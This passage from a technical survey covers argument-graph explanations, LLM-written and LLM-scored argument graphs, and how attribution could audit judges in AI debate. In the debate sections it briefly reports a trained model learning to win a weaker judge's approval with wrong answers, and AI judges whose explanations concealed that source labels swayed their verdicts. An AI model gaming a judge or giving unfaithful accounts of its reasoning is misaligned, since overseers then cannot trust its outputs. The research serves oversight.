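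No explanation exists if the arguments that may change have no path to either of two topics, because they cannot alter the topics' order. Two topics with identical attackers and supporters also cannot swap places unless their own initial strengths may change. An explanation does exist if the user may change the topics' initial strengths, the topics do not affect one another, and changes elsewhere can reduce the strength of all their attackers and supporters to 0. The user can then give the topics initial strengths in the desired order.

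For other cases, Kampik and colleagues use a search that adds up the score differences between all pairs of topics in the wrong order. It then changes each adjustable initial strength slightly, recomputes the graph to see how the total changes, and adjusts all the strengths in the direction that lowers the total. It stops when the total reaches 0 or after 100 rounds.

They tested it on randomly generated graphs, with arguments arranged in layers and the topics in the last one. Each percentage below is for 100 graphs under DF-QuAD. The first figure in each cell is for graphs with two layers between the first and the last, and the second figure is for graphs with three.

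| Arguments that may change | 3 topics | 8 topics |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0%, 3% | 0%, 0% |
| Middle layers | 83%, 87% | 33%, 24% |
| All | 100%, 100% | 100%, 99% |

The near-perfect last row is the least informative, because an explanation always exists when the user can reduce everything else to 0 and choose the topics' strengths directly. In a dispute, that amounts to winning by changing the conclusion's initial strength.

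Saturation probably explains the first row. Arguments in the third layer of these graphs have 32 or 64 attackers and supporters, so both DF-QuAD products are close to 0. The arguments therefore stay near their initial strengths whatever happens in the first layer. QE doesn't use such products, and with three topics its success rates for the first layer were 35 and 30 per cent.

A failed search does not show that the desired order is impossible. Allowing the first layer to change as well as the middle layers can only add solutions, yet doing so lowered the success rate in the largest graphs from 24 to 19 per cent, which suggests that the search misses some. The search also does not minimize the total change, so the change it finds may be much larger than necessary.

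### Changing the links instead

Someone may accept a claim and still deny that it matters much to the question. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* handles this by giving every link a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the attacker or supporter before that strength affects the target. The initial strength then represents belief in an argument, and the weight represents its relevance.

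If both Mill Street links start with a weight of 1, lowering the weight of *b*'s attack to 2/3 raises the proposal to 0.25, and lowering it to 0 raises the proposal to 0.5. A councillor who fully accepts the claim about lost trade can therefore use this weight to reach a verdict that no change to *b*'s initial strength would produce. Lowering the weight of *c*'s support is less useful, because even a weight of 0 raises the proposal only to 0.25.

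The gradient is −0.375 for the weight of *b*'s attack and −0.125 for the weight of *c*'s support. These equal their removal contributions because the verdict changes linearly as either weight falls from 1 to 0.

The paper also shows how to find the range of possible verdicts. The verdict is highest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is lowest with the same weights, except that direct attacks on the topic have a weight of 1 and direct supports have a weight of 0. Every score in between is attainable if the semantics is continuous. On Mill Street the range is 0.125 to 0.5, so reweighting the links can't raise the proposal's score to 0.6.

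To reach a target verdict, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient until the verdict is within 0.01 of the target. It succeeded on every random graph tested, with up to 100 arguments in one experiment and up to 904 links in another. In the first experiment it never took more than four attempts, but the targets were the midpoints of the attainable ranges, so a solution always existed.

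The paper's film example shows why that condition matters. The film scores 0.827, and a user wants 0.3. The semantics in this example adds the weighted strengths of supporters to the log-odds of the film's initial strength and subtracts those of attackers. The supporters have strengths of 0.168 and 0.125, and the one attacker has 0.02. Reweighting can therefore lower the log-odds by at most 0.313, from 1.56 to 1.25. That gives a score of about 0.78, so no choice of weights can reach 0.3. A system that lets people contest a verdict should calculate the attainable range before it offers them a target.

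### Why a ranking flipped after an update

A judge may also want to know why the leading answer changed when new arguments arrived. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, compare the graphs before and after an update and look for the changes responsible. They distinguish three kinds of explanation:

- A *sufficient* explanation is a set of arguments whose changes alter the ranking even if nothing else changes.
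- A *counterfactual* explanation is a sufficient one whose reversal restores the old ranking while the other changes stay in place.
- A *necessary* explanation is a smallest sufficient set that shares at least one argument with every sufficient explanation.

Their main example concerns whether to buy or sell a commodity. It uses a simple semantics that adds the strengths of supporters to an argument's initial strength and subtracts those of attackers, with no upper or lower limit. At first "buy" has an initial strength of 1 and "sell" has 5. A market condition *m*, with strength 1, supports buying and attacks selling. The update raises the initial strength of *m* to 2 and adds two arguments. The first, *n*, has an initial strength of 3 and attacks "sell". The second, *k*, has strength 1, attacks *m* and supports *n*. Applying every combination of these changes gives:

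| Changes applied | "Buy" | "Sell" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| *m* | 3 | 3 |
| *n* | 2 | 1 |
| *k* | 1 | 5 |
| *m* and *k* | 2 | 4 |
| *n* and *k* | 1 | 1 |
| *m* and *n* | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

The change to *m* is sufficient because a tie counts as a change of ranking. The addition of *n* is also sufficient. Only *n* is a counterfactual explanation, because removing it from the full update puts "sell" back in front, by 4 to 2, while undoing the change to *m* leaves a tie. The necessary explanation is *m* and *n* together, since the ranking cannot change unless *m* changes or *n* is added.

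The change to *m* is sufficient because it alters the ranking by itself, but it has no effect on the ranking once *k* is added. Its sufficiency also depends on how ties are treated. If only a strict reversal counted, *m* would no longer be sufficient, and *n* would be the whole explanation.

The definition of a counterfactual explanation also excludes some changes that most people would call decisive. In another example, two answers start at 1 and 6. The update adds two supporters of the weaker answer, each with strength 2, and an attacker of the stronger one with strength 4. The scores become 5 and 2. Without the attacker they would be 5 and 6, so the ranking would not have changed. But the attacker is not a counterfactual explanation, because by itself it lowers the stronger answer to 2, which is still ahead of 1. The minimal counterfactual explanations each combine the attacker with one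 of the supporters. A judge who wants to know which single argument's withdrawal would restore the old ranking can find it by removing each one in turn and recomputing the scores.

When the ranking has changed, at least one explanation of each kind exists, and none is empty. Finding the smallest ones can take a long time. The algorithm skips arguments that did not change or have no path to either topic, and it tries small sets before large ones, but twenty changed arguments still form about a million sets. The algorithm also treats all the changes to one argument as a unit. If an update alters an argument's initial strength and adds two attacks from it, the explanation includes the argument but doesn't show which changes mattered.

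## Argument graphs written and scored by language models

Every calculation so far began with a finished graph. Few disputes come with one, so recent systems use a language model to write the arguments and set their initial strengths. The attribution methods apply to these graphs unchanged, but the results depend on text and scores that the model might have produced differently.

### From a claim to a verdict

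Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced the design that later systems build on. They call it an argumentative large language model, or ArgLLM, and it handles a claim in three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In the deeper version it then writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
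2. In a separate prompt, the model states as a percentage how confident it is that each argument makes a compelling case for or against its target. This becomes the argument's initial strength. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's stated confidence in it.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the answer was "true", whereas direct questioning and step-by-step reasoning both gave "false".

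The team tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. Averaged over the models, the accuracies are:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
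| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ArgLLM, claim at 0.5, one layer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ArgLLM, claim at 0.5, two layers | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ArgLLM, claim at stated confidence, one layer | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| ArgLLM, claim at stated confidence, two layers | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

When the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments count, the system does worse than the same models answering directly. Starting from the model's stated confidence recovers the loss, but the arguments then add almost nothing to that confidence. The overall average rises from 0.657 to 0.660 with one layer and falls slightly with two. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute figures.

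The stronger case for the method is that anyone can recompute its verdict and dispute it. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict. Such corrections cannot move the verdict in the wrong direction, because each argument in these graphs has only one path to the claim.

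### Training the scorer and the writer

In May 2026, Freedman and colleagues replaced the prompted scores with trained ones. Their scorer is a language model with a small network on top that outputs a number from 0 to 1. It first learns to imitate the scores that an untrained model gives when prompted. It then trains on claims labelled true, false or uncertain, using the backward pass described earlier. The labels don't include scores for individual arguments. The writer is trained separately with reinforcement learning. It receives a full reward when its arguments lead to the right verdict, and otherwise a reward that shrinks as the claim's final score gets further from the correct range.

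The main tests used the model Qwen3-8B on 750 claims and on 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC figures average the accuracies for the three labels, because most of the dataset's claims are false.

| Arguments | Scores | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | None | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Untrained writer | All 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
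| Untrained writer | Prompted | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Trained writer | Prompted | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Untrained writer | Trained | 0.677 | 0.460 |
| Trained writer | Trained | 0.668 | 0.458 |

Training the scorer helped far more than training the writer. On AVeriTeC, prompted scores did no better than giving every argument 0.5, which suggests that they contained little useful information. The trained scorer compares less favourably with direct answers once those are trained too. The best directly trained models reached 0.659 on the first set and 0.485 on AVeriTeC, and 0.659 lies within the trained scorer's 95 per cent confidence interval (0.643 to 0.712). With a second model, Gemma, the trained scorers did worse than the direct answer on both sets.

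### Graphs built around speakers, and a tool for disputing them

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, from November 2026, adapts the design to debates people have already held. The claim is a statement about the outcome, for example that one side gained more audience support. For each speaker, a language model reads the debate and writes an argument for or against the claim from that speaker's point of view. In a second round, it writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, targeting first-round arguments. It scores an argument's validity separately from its bearing on the target, and the score for bearing becomes a link weight. A different model, built to choose between fixed answers, supplies the claim's initial strength.

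This system was right on 78.4 per cent of 2,186 cases from six datasets, compared with 74.4 per cent for asking the language model directly and 64.6 per cent for an ArgLLM of the same depth. But the model that supplied the claim's initial strength reached 77.0 per cent by itself, so the graph added only 1.4 points. Where that model was at least 80 per cent confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Most of the benefit came from cases where the model was unsure.

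*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool for disputing an ArgLLM's verdict. Users can change an argument's initial strength with a slider, add attackers and supporters, upload documents for the model to draw on, and choose between DF-QuAD, QE and the Euler-based semantics. The tool handles one claim and one user at a time. With two layers and up to four attackers and four supporters per argument, a graph can have 73 arguments, too many for a user to try every slider. Gradients would show which sliders move the verdict most. The original ArgLLM team had already suggested using attributions to find the arguments worth checking.

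### What the contributions explain

Once the model has written and scored the graph, DF-QuAD computes the verdict deterministically, with no further judgement. Removal contributions and exact Shapley contributions describe that calculation without error.

In a debate from the November paper on accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the score of the claim that the "for" side would win rose from 0.385 to 0.526, which gave the correct answer. Two rebuttals had weakened arguments against the claim. Setting the weights of their two links to 0 lowers the claim's final score to 0.492, so together the rebuttals contribute +0.034. This is only about a quarter of the total rise, but it was enough to change the answer.

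In the smallest ArgLLM graphs, attribution has much less to add. If the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength $s$ and one attacker of strength $r$, DF-QuAD gives

$$\sigma(a)=0.5+0.5\,(s-r).$$

Under DF-QuAD, removal and Shapley values both give the supporter $+s/2$ and the attacker $-r/2$, which are half the model's own scores. With the Kepler scores of 0.85 and 0.70, the contributions are +0.425 and −0.35. Under QE the claim also finishes above 0.5, as it does whenever $s$ is larger than $r$. But the removal contributions are then +0.175 and −0.199, so the attacker appears to matter more than the supporter, even though the supporter has the higher score. DF-QuAD and QE were almost equally accurate in the ArgLLM experiments, but they can give different explanations of the same verdict.

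Contributions also leave out the claim's own initial strength. For the Kepler claim to finish at 0.75 under DF-QuAD, it must have started at about 0.7. From there the Shapley contributions are +0.395 for the supporter and −0.35 for the attacker, a net change of 0.045. The claim would have counted as true without any arguments. Most of its final strength came from the model's initial confidence, and no contribution function explains the source of that confidence. Initial strengths also matter in the speaker-based system, whose accuracy falls from 78.4 to 74.8 per cent when every claim starts at 0.5.

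Attribution also cannot explain why the model wrote these arguments and not others. An important objection that the model omitted has no node in the graph and therefore no contribution. In the speaker-based system, the model may add its own reasons, so a speaker can receive credit for an argument they never made.

The trained scorer reads the claim together with the argument, and its training rewards correct verdicts, so it could learn to give supporters high scores whenever it recognizes a true claim, however poor the supporters are. Freedman and colleagues did not test for this directly, but they checked whether their scorers could rank sets of four arguments written to be successively weaker. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the intended order, compared with 0.709 for the scorer that reached an accuracy of 0.677 on the 750 claims. Extra training on rankings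 and paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.921 but lowered accuracy on those claims to 0.584. This loss may be avoidable, since a scorer trained through QE with the same extra training had an accuracy of 0.680. A scorer that produces good verdicts may still score individual arguments poorly, which would make the contributions computed from its scores less reliable.

### How stable the scores and links are

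Several of these studies measured how much scores or links depend on wording, method or model, but none measured how much an argument's contribution varies when the same model processes the same claim again.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) kept the ArgLLM design and varied how it scores arguments. They compared prompting with three methods that estimate confidence from how well ten sampled outputs agree. Prompting was best or joint best in 25 of 36 configurations and never significantly worse than the best. The choice of method made a large difference for Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim. With one layer of arguments and the claim starting at 0.5, accuracy was 0.656 with prompting and between 0.464 and 0.526 with the other methods. Guessing would give about 0.5. The gap narrowed when the claim started from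 the model's stated confidence, because the argument scores then mattered less. Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The wording of the prompts also affects the result. The ArgLLM team tested all nine pairings of three argument-writing prompts and three scoring prompts on 200 claims. For Mistral on TruthfulClaim, with one layer and a neutral start, accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.67.

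Accuracy measures the scores only indirectly, since they can change considerably without moving a claim across the threshold. The 2026 training study measured them directly by having a model reword arguments without changing their meaning. The untrained model's scores for equivalent wordings had an average variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. Training reduced the standard deviation to between 0.07 and 0.09.

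Prompted scores also tend to cluster. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracted seven arguments from a debate on a carbon tax, and their prompted scores were all 0.8 or 0.9. The paper adjusted each score by how predictable the argument's words were to the model, given the preceding text. The score for an appeal to the economic reality facing the people of Birmingham fell from 0.9 to 0.40, and the scores for two arguments about investing the revenue rose from 0.8 to 1. Over ten debates, the adjustment hardly changed the average score but raised the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.25.

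Alfano and colleagues regard the wider spread as more meaningful, but they had no human ratings to compare it with, and predictable wording is not evidence of truth. The adjustment also complicates attribution, because it compares each argument's predictability with that of the others in the debate. Deleting one argument can therefore change the initial strengths of the rest, which a removal contribution assumes are fixed.

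The links are even less stable. On the same ten debates, prompting labelled 33 per cent of the possible pairs as attacks and 46 per cent as supports, while a method based on the model's internal probabilities labelled 46 per cent as attacks and 35 per cent as supports. The second set of labels looks more plausible, because 7 per cent of its attacks are between arguments by the same speaker, compared with 18 per cent in the first set.

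In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) compared model labels with human ones for 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled 74 per cent of the pairs as attack, support or neither, compared with 68 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 per cent for Qwen3 30B. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained for this task on eight datasets labelled only 21 per cent correctly. Adding two worked examples to the prompt barely changed Haiku 4.5's accuracy but lowered Qwen3's to 45 per cent.

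The task itself is part of the difficulty, since the human coders agreed with each other on only 76.6 per cent of pairs. A model that agrees with the coders about as often as they agree with each other may be near the limit of what this test can measure. The disagreement affects attribution whoever is right, because reversing a link's label reverses the sign of every contribution that reaches the topic through that link.

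The verdict also depends on the text used to build the graph. Cunningham and colleagues built graphs from full debates and from summaries written by language models. A proposal to continue a programme for better regulation had a final score of 0.47 in the graph of the debate, 0.54 in the graph of Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in the graph of Haiku's summary, where only one direct attack on the proposal remained. An attribution computed from the Haiku graph would accurately explain the score of 0.89, but the debate itself did not support that verdict.

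### Score noise on Mill Street

Suppose a model had scored the claim about lost trade (*b*) at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.11, these scores are a little under two standard deviations from 0.5, so errors of this size would be unusual but not rare. The proposal (*a*) and the claim that customers arrive by car (*c*) keep their initial strengths of 0.5. The verdicts and removal contributions become:

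| Initial strength of *b* | Verdict, DF-QuAD | *b* | *c* | Verdict, QE | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.175 | −0.325 | −0.175 | 0.419 | −0.081 | −0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.368 | −0.132 | −0.032 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | −0.425 | −0.075 | 0.317 | −0.183 | −0.019 |

The contribution of *c* more than halves between the first row and the last, although nobody has changed *c* or its score. The stronger *b* is to begin with, the less room *c* has to strengthen it. Under DF-QuAD the contributions are

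$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{R}_a(b)=-0.25\,(1+\tau(b)),\qquad \mathrm{Ctrb}^{R}_a(c)=-0.25\,(1-\tau(b)),$$

so any error in the score of *b* moves credit from one argument to the other while their total stays at −0.5. An error of one standard deviation moves about 0.03, nearly a quarter of the figure for *c*.

Some conclusions hold despite the noise. In every row, both arguments count against the proposal, *b* has the larger removal contribution, and a council with a threshold of 0.25 would reject the proposal under DF-QuAD. The ratio of the removal contributions ranges from 1.9 to 5.7, so the claim that *b* mattered three times as much as *c* does not hold. The ratio of the Shapley contributions is no steadier, ranging from 2.7 to 10.3. The order of the gradients also changes. The gradient of *b* stays at −0.25, while that of *c* goes from −0.35 to −0.15, so *c* ranks first in the top row and second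 in the bottom one.

Removal contributions can be even more sensitive to the scores when arguments overlap, and overlap is likely because models tend to give high, clustered scores. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has three attackers, each scored 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, each attacker has a removal contribution of −0.016. If one score rises to 0.9, the contributions of the other two halve to −0.008, although the verdict moves by only 0.002. Their Shapley contributions change much less, from −0.165 to −0.156, so Shapley values are the better choice when the scores are noisy and the arguments overlap.

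An auditor can measure this sensitivity by rewording the arguments, having the model score them again and reporting the range of contributions. The same check should cover the links, where a single error can do more damage. If the model labelled *c* as attacking *b* instead of supporting it, *b* would fall to 0.25 and the Mill Street proposal would finish at 0.375. The removal contribution of *c* would change from −0.125 to +0.125, and the council would approve the closure.

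## Whether attribution can show a debate judge or auditor what decided the outcome

In the systems just described, a language model usually writes the arguments for both sides. In AI debate, two systems argue against each other, and a judge who is less knowledgeable or capable than either of them decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to check in full. In many versions, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and the process repeats until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

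Attribution adds little when a debate follows one subclaim to the end, because everyone can see which subclaim the judge ruled on. The judge may also need to read very little of such a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates could answer the question, a suitable debate lets the judge decide from at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits of the transcript, or about 23 bits for a million gates. But *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. A judge who weighs several subclaims and gives a graded verdict may not know which of them decided it.

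Debate experiments published in 2026 gave encouraging but uneven results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79, though that drop may be due to chance.

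### Three kinds of verdict

What an attribution can show depends on how the debate produces its verdict:

- *Graph verdict.* A program computes the verdict from a graph whose arguments, links and initial strengths are all on record. Attribution describes this calculation exactly.
- *Scored verdict.* The judge scores each subclaim, and a program combines the scores. Attribution is exact only if we take the scores as given.
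- *Holistic verdict.* The judge reads the whole transcript and gives one score. Any graph is then somebody's model of the judge, and attribution describes the model.

In the Mill Street example, the removal calculation could understate the effect of the claim that customers arrive by car (*c*). Suppose the judge gave the claim about lost trade (*b*) a score of 0.5 partly because *c* was in the transcript. If an auditor deletes *c* and asks for new scores, the score for *b* might drop to 0.3. Under DF-QuAD, the proposal would then finish at 0.35 instead of the predicted 0.25. The effect of *c* would be −0.225 instead of −0.125, because *c* had influenced the verdict through the judge's score for *b* as well as through its link.

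When a judge gives a holistic verdict, a graph can reproduce the score and still be wrong about the reasons for it. Suppose the judge gives the Mill Street proposal 0.37. Under QE, the usual graph produces 0.368, but so does a graph in which *b* has strength 0.2, *c* has strength 0.4, and both attack the proposal directly. In the usual graph, the removal contributions are −0.132 for *b* and −0.032 for *c*. In the alternative, they are −0.063 and −0.113, so *c* matters more. An auditor cannot tell from one score which graph is the better model.

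### Rerunning the judge

The two graphs do make different predictions about a debate without *b*. The usual graph predicts a score of 0.5, and the alternative predicts 0.43. An auditor can therefore delete *b* from the transcript and see what the judge does. Nobody appears to have tested an attribution in this way on a debate, so the following procedure is a proposal assembled from published parts:

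1. Have the judge score the full transcript many times, and take the average.
2. Check that the graph's verdict matches this average.
3. Compute the removal contributions, and write down the score that the graph predicts without the top subclaim.
4. Delete that subclaim, have the judge score the new transcript equally often, and compare the average with the prediction.
5. Repeat the deletion with a passage of similar length that should contribute nothing.

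Removal is the right method here because the contribution it assigns to an argument predicts how the score would change if that argument were deleted. The last step controls for length. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Deleting a long subclaim from such a debate could change the score even if the subclaim's content had no influence.

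Deletion is already a standard way to study what language models rely on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) investigates which sentences in a source text led a model to write a particular statement. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the statement remains, and fits a weighted sum to the results. With only 32 random deletions, the weights were at least as good as those from the other methods tested, including deleting each sentence separately. As *SelfCite* (2025) explains, the procedure draws every subset with equal probability. The fitted weights therefore resemble the Banzhaf index more than Shapley values. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates one-at-a-time deletion with less computation, in some cases by using more than one model. An auditor should be wary of using another model in place of the judge, since it may respond to different subclaims.

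These methods do not need an argument graph. A graph is useful mainly because it takes little compute, so an auditor can use it to choose one subclaim for the deletion test, which takes much more. It also shows a possible route by which a subclaim affected the verdict. An auditor with enough compute to delete every subclaim in turn does not need the graph to rank them.

The closest published test on debates, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), deleted all the rebuttals at once. One model solved programming or logic problems and another criticized the solutions. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases when it saw only the opening statements. The rebuttals as a group therefore had almost no removal contribution, although some may have repeated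 points already made in the openings.

A judge may also infer a deleted subclaim from the text that remains. In the Mill Street graph, *c* has no path to the proposal once *b* is deleted. But a judge who reads that most customers arrive by car may still work out the danger to the shops. The score would then rise less than the graph predicts, even if the graph was right about the original debate. Before concluding that the graph is wrong, an auditor should check whether a judge could infer the deleted subclaim from the shortened transcript.

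### How many runs the test needs

An AI judge may give different scores to the same transcript. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of its scores, and let $m$ be the number of runs on each transcript. The difference between two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. An effect of size $e$ equals two standard errors when

$$m=\frac{8s^2}{e^2}.$$

With $s=0.1$ and $e=0.05$, this gives 32 runs per transcript. The standard deviation of 0.1 is assumed, but it is close to the 0.11 that Freedman and colleagues found when a model scored reworded arguments. With 32 runs, a test would still miss a true effect of 0.05 about half the time, since the measured effect is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 65 runs per transcript.

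The table compares the resources four tests need to reach standard errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on a debate with ten subclaims.

| Test | Different transcripts | Judge runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top subclaim | 2 | 64 |
| Delete each subclaim in turn | 11 | 352 |
| Keep or delete each subclaim by coin toss | up to 64 | 64 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If the judge always gave the same transcript the same score, deleting each of the ten subclaims in turn would take 11 runs, including one on the full transcript. Exact Shapley values would take 1,024 runs, one for each subset of the subclaims. If the judge's scores are noisy, one run per subset is still enough to estimate the Shapley values, because averaging over so many transcripts cancels most of the noise.

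Deciding each deletion by coin toss takes surprisingly few runs because every run provides information about all ten subclaims. However, this measures a subclaim's average effect when about half the others are missing, and strong interactions between subclaims make the estimates less precise. Many of the transcripts may also make little sense. Deleting all ten subclaims in turn also risks a false positive. If none of them had any effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one appeared to have an effect of two standard errors. Deleting only the top subclaim, chosen before running the judge, avoids this.

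Yes-or-no verdicts need far more runs because their standard deviation can be as high as 0.5. Detecting a change of five percentage points in the share of yes votes could take 800 votes per transcript. The remedy for an AI judge is to ask it for a score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with seven AI judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, then applied their own threshold to the scores.

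Testing human judges is harder because they remember the transcript, so each version needs new people. Carro and colleagues' five human experiments had 507 participants in total, fewer than the 800 that one transcript might require. But about 22 people per transcript would be enough to detect a very large effect, such as a change of 30 percentage points in the share of yes votes when a subclaim is deleted.

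### When the score does not move

If the auditor deletes the top subclaim and the average score stays the same, the graph may be wrong, another subclaim may have made the deleted one redundant, or the judge may hardly respond to the transcript at all.

In two studies, judges usually kept their verdict after edits that should have changed it. Chen and colleagues asked their judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The judges kept the same verdict 94.5 per cent of the time after edits that should have made no difference, but changed it only 31.9 per cent of the time after edits that human annotators agreed should change it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar failure with answers from health conversations. When the researchers reversed the part of an answer that bore on a grading criterion, the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7 per cent of 493 cases.

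An auditor can check how much the judge's prior opinion determined the verdict by having the judge score the question without a transcript. If that score is close to the score after the full debate, the prior opinion produced most of the verdict, and no subclaim deserves much credit. Carro and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking their judges for an answer before and after the debate. If the debate changed the judge's score, deleting the top subclaim together with its likely substitutes can show whether redundancy explains the result.

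Softening a subclaim is a less reliable test than deleting it. Chen and colleagues' judges were 12.1 percentage points better at noticing when a claim was broadened than when it was made more confident. An auditor who checks a gradient by making a subclaim slightly more hesitant is therefore relying on a kind of change that these judges often missed.

The auditor also needs the judge's raw output. In the 2026 study *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of AI judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the program saved only the verdicts, and it recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round answer. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from unreadable first-round answers, and nobody can check this without repeating the experiment.

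### Why not ask the judge?

A judge's explanation takes one extra paragraph, whereas the rerun test takes dozens of runs. However, the explanation may leave out what influenced the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries. In most of their tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, at first with the labels the wrong way round. When they corrected the labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, although the summaries had not changed.

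The explanations also changed when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to believe, because distances this large on their formula would mean the two explanations were nearly opposite in meaning. The study gives no confidence intervals. The changed verdicts are better evidence that labels influenced these judges. An explanation that covered only the quality of the summaries would have hidden that influence.

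Their remedy is more useful for attribution than their measurements. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text each time, and is not allowed to change them later. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. With this procedure, correcting the labels changed only 5 to 22 per cent of verdicts.

In a debate, the same procedure could turn a holistic verdict into a scored one. The judge would score each subclaim from fixed notes, and a program would compute the verdict from those scores. Attribution would then describe how the scores produced the verdict, without guessing at the judge's method. This seems more worthwhile than reconstructing a holistic verdict afterwards, but the computed verdict might be less accurate, as it was for ArgLLMs that relied on their arguments alone.

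### Presenting the result as a dispute

Čyras and colleagues designed dispute trees that show how the arguments attack and support one another, which a list of contributions does not. The topic is at the root, and each branch follows a chain of these relations back from it. Each argument is labelled "proponent" if its contribution is 0 or more and "opponent" if it is negative. An argument with several routes to the topic appears once for each route.

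The tree does not have to include every argument. Čyras and colleagues call a tree sufficient if it establishes the direction of the topic's change in strength, no matter which other arguments from the graph are added to it. For example, if in the full graph the topic's final strength is at least its initial strength, the same must hold in the tree and in any larger tree that contains it.

Their example has a topic *a* that rises from 0.5 to 0.519 under QE. The letters have nothing to do with Mill Street.

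| Argument | Links | Initial strength | Final strength | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | supports *a* | 0.2 | 0.172 | +0.158 |
| *c* | attacks *a* | 0.85 | 0.625 | −0.134 |
| *d* | supports *a* | 0.65 | 0.65 | +0.183 |
| *e* | attacks *b*, supports *c* | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.123 |
| *f* | attacks *c* | 1 | 1 | +0.101 |

The smallest sufficient tree contains *a*, *c*, *d* and *f*. In this tree, *d* supports the topic, *c* attacks it, and *f* answers *c*. These arguments alone put the topic at 0.524. Adding *e* lowers the value to 0.5003, which is still above 0.5, and adding *b* can only raise it.

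The tree and the gradients highlight different arguments. Of the five, *f* has the smallest gradient, yet it is a necessary part of the tree. Deleting *f* from the full graph would lower the topic's score to 0.499, while deleting *b*, which has the second-largest gradient, would leave it at 0.5003. If the judge accepts claims that score at least 0.5, *f* is decisive and *b* is not. The tree is therefore a better guide than the gradients when the decision depends on a threshold.

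However, the tree's guarantee depends on exact scores. If *e* had a strength of 0.45 instead of 0.4, adding it would lower the topic's strength to just below 0.5, and the tree would no longer be sufficient. Noise of this size is common when language models set the scores, so an auditor should check how much each score can change before the tree fails.

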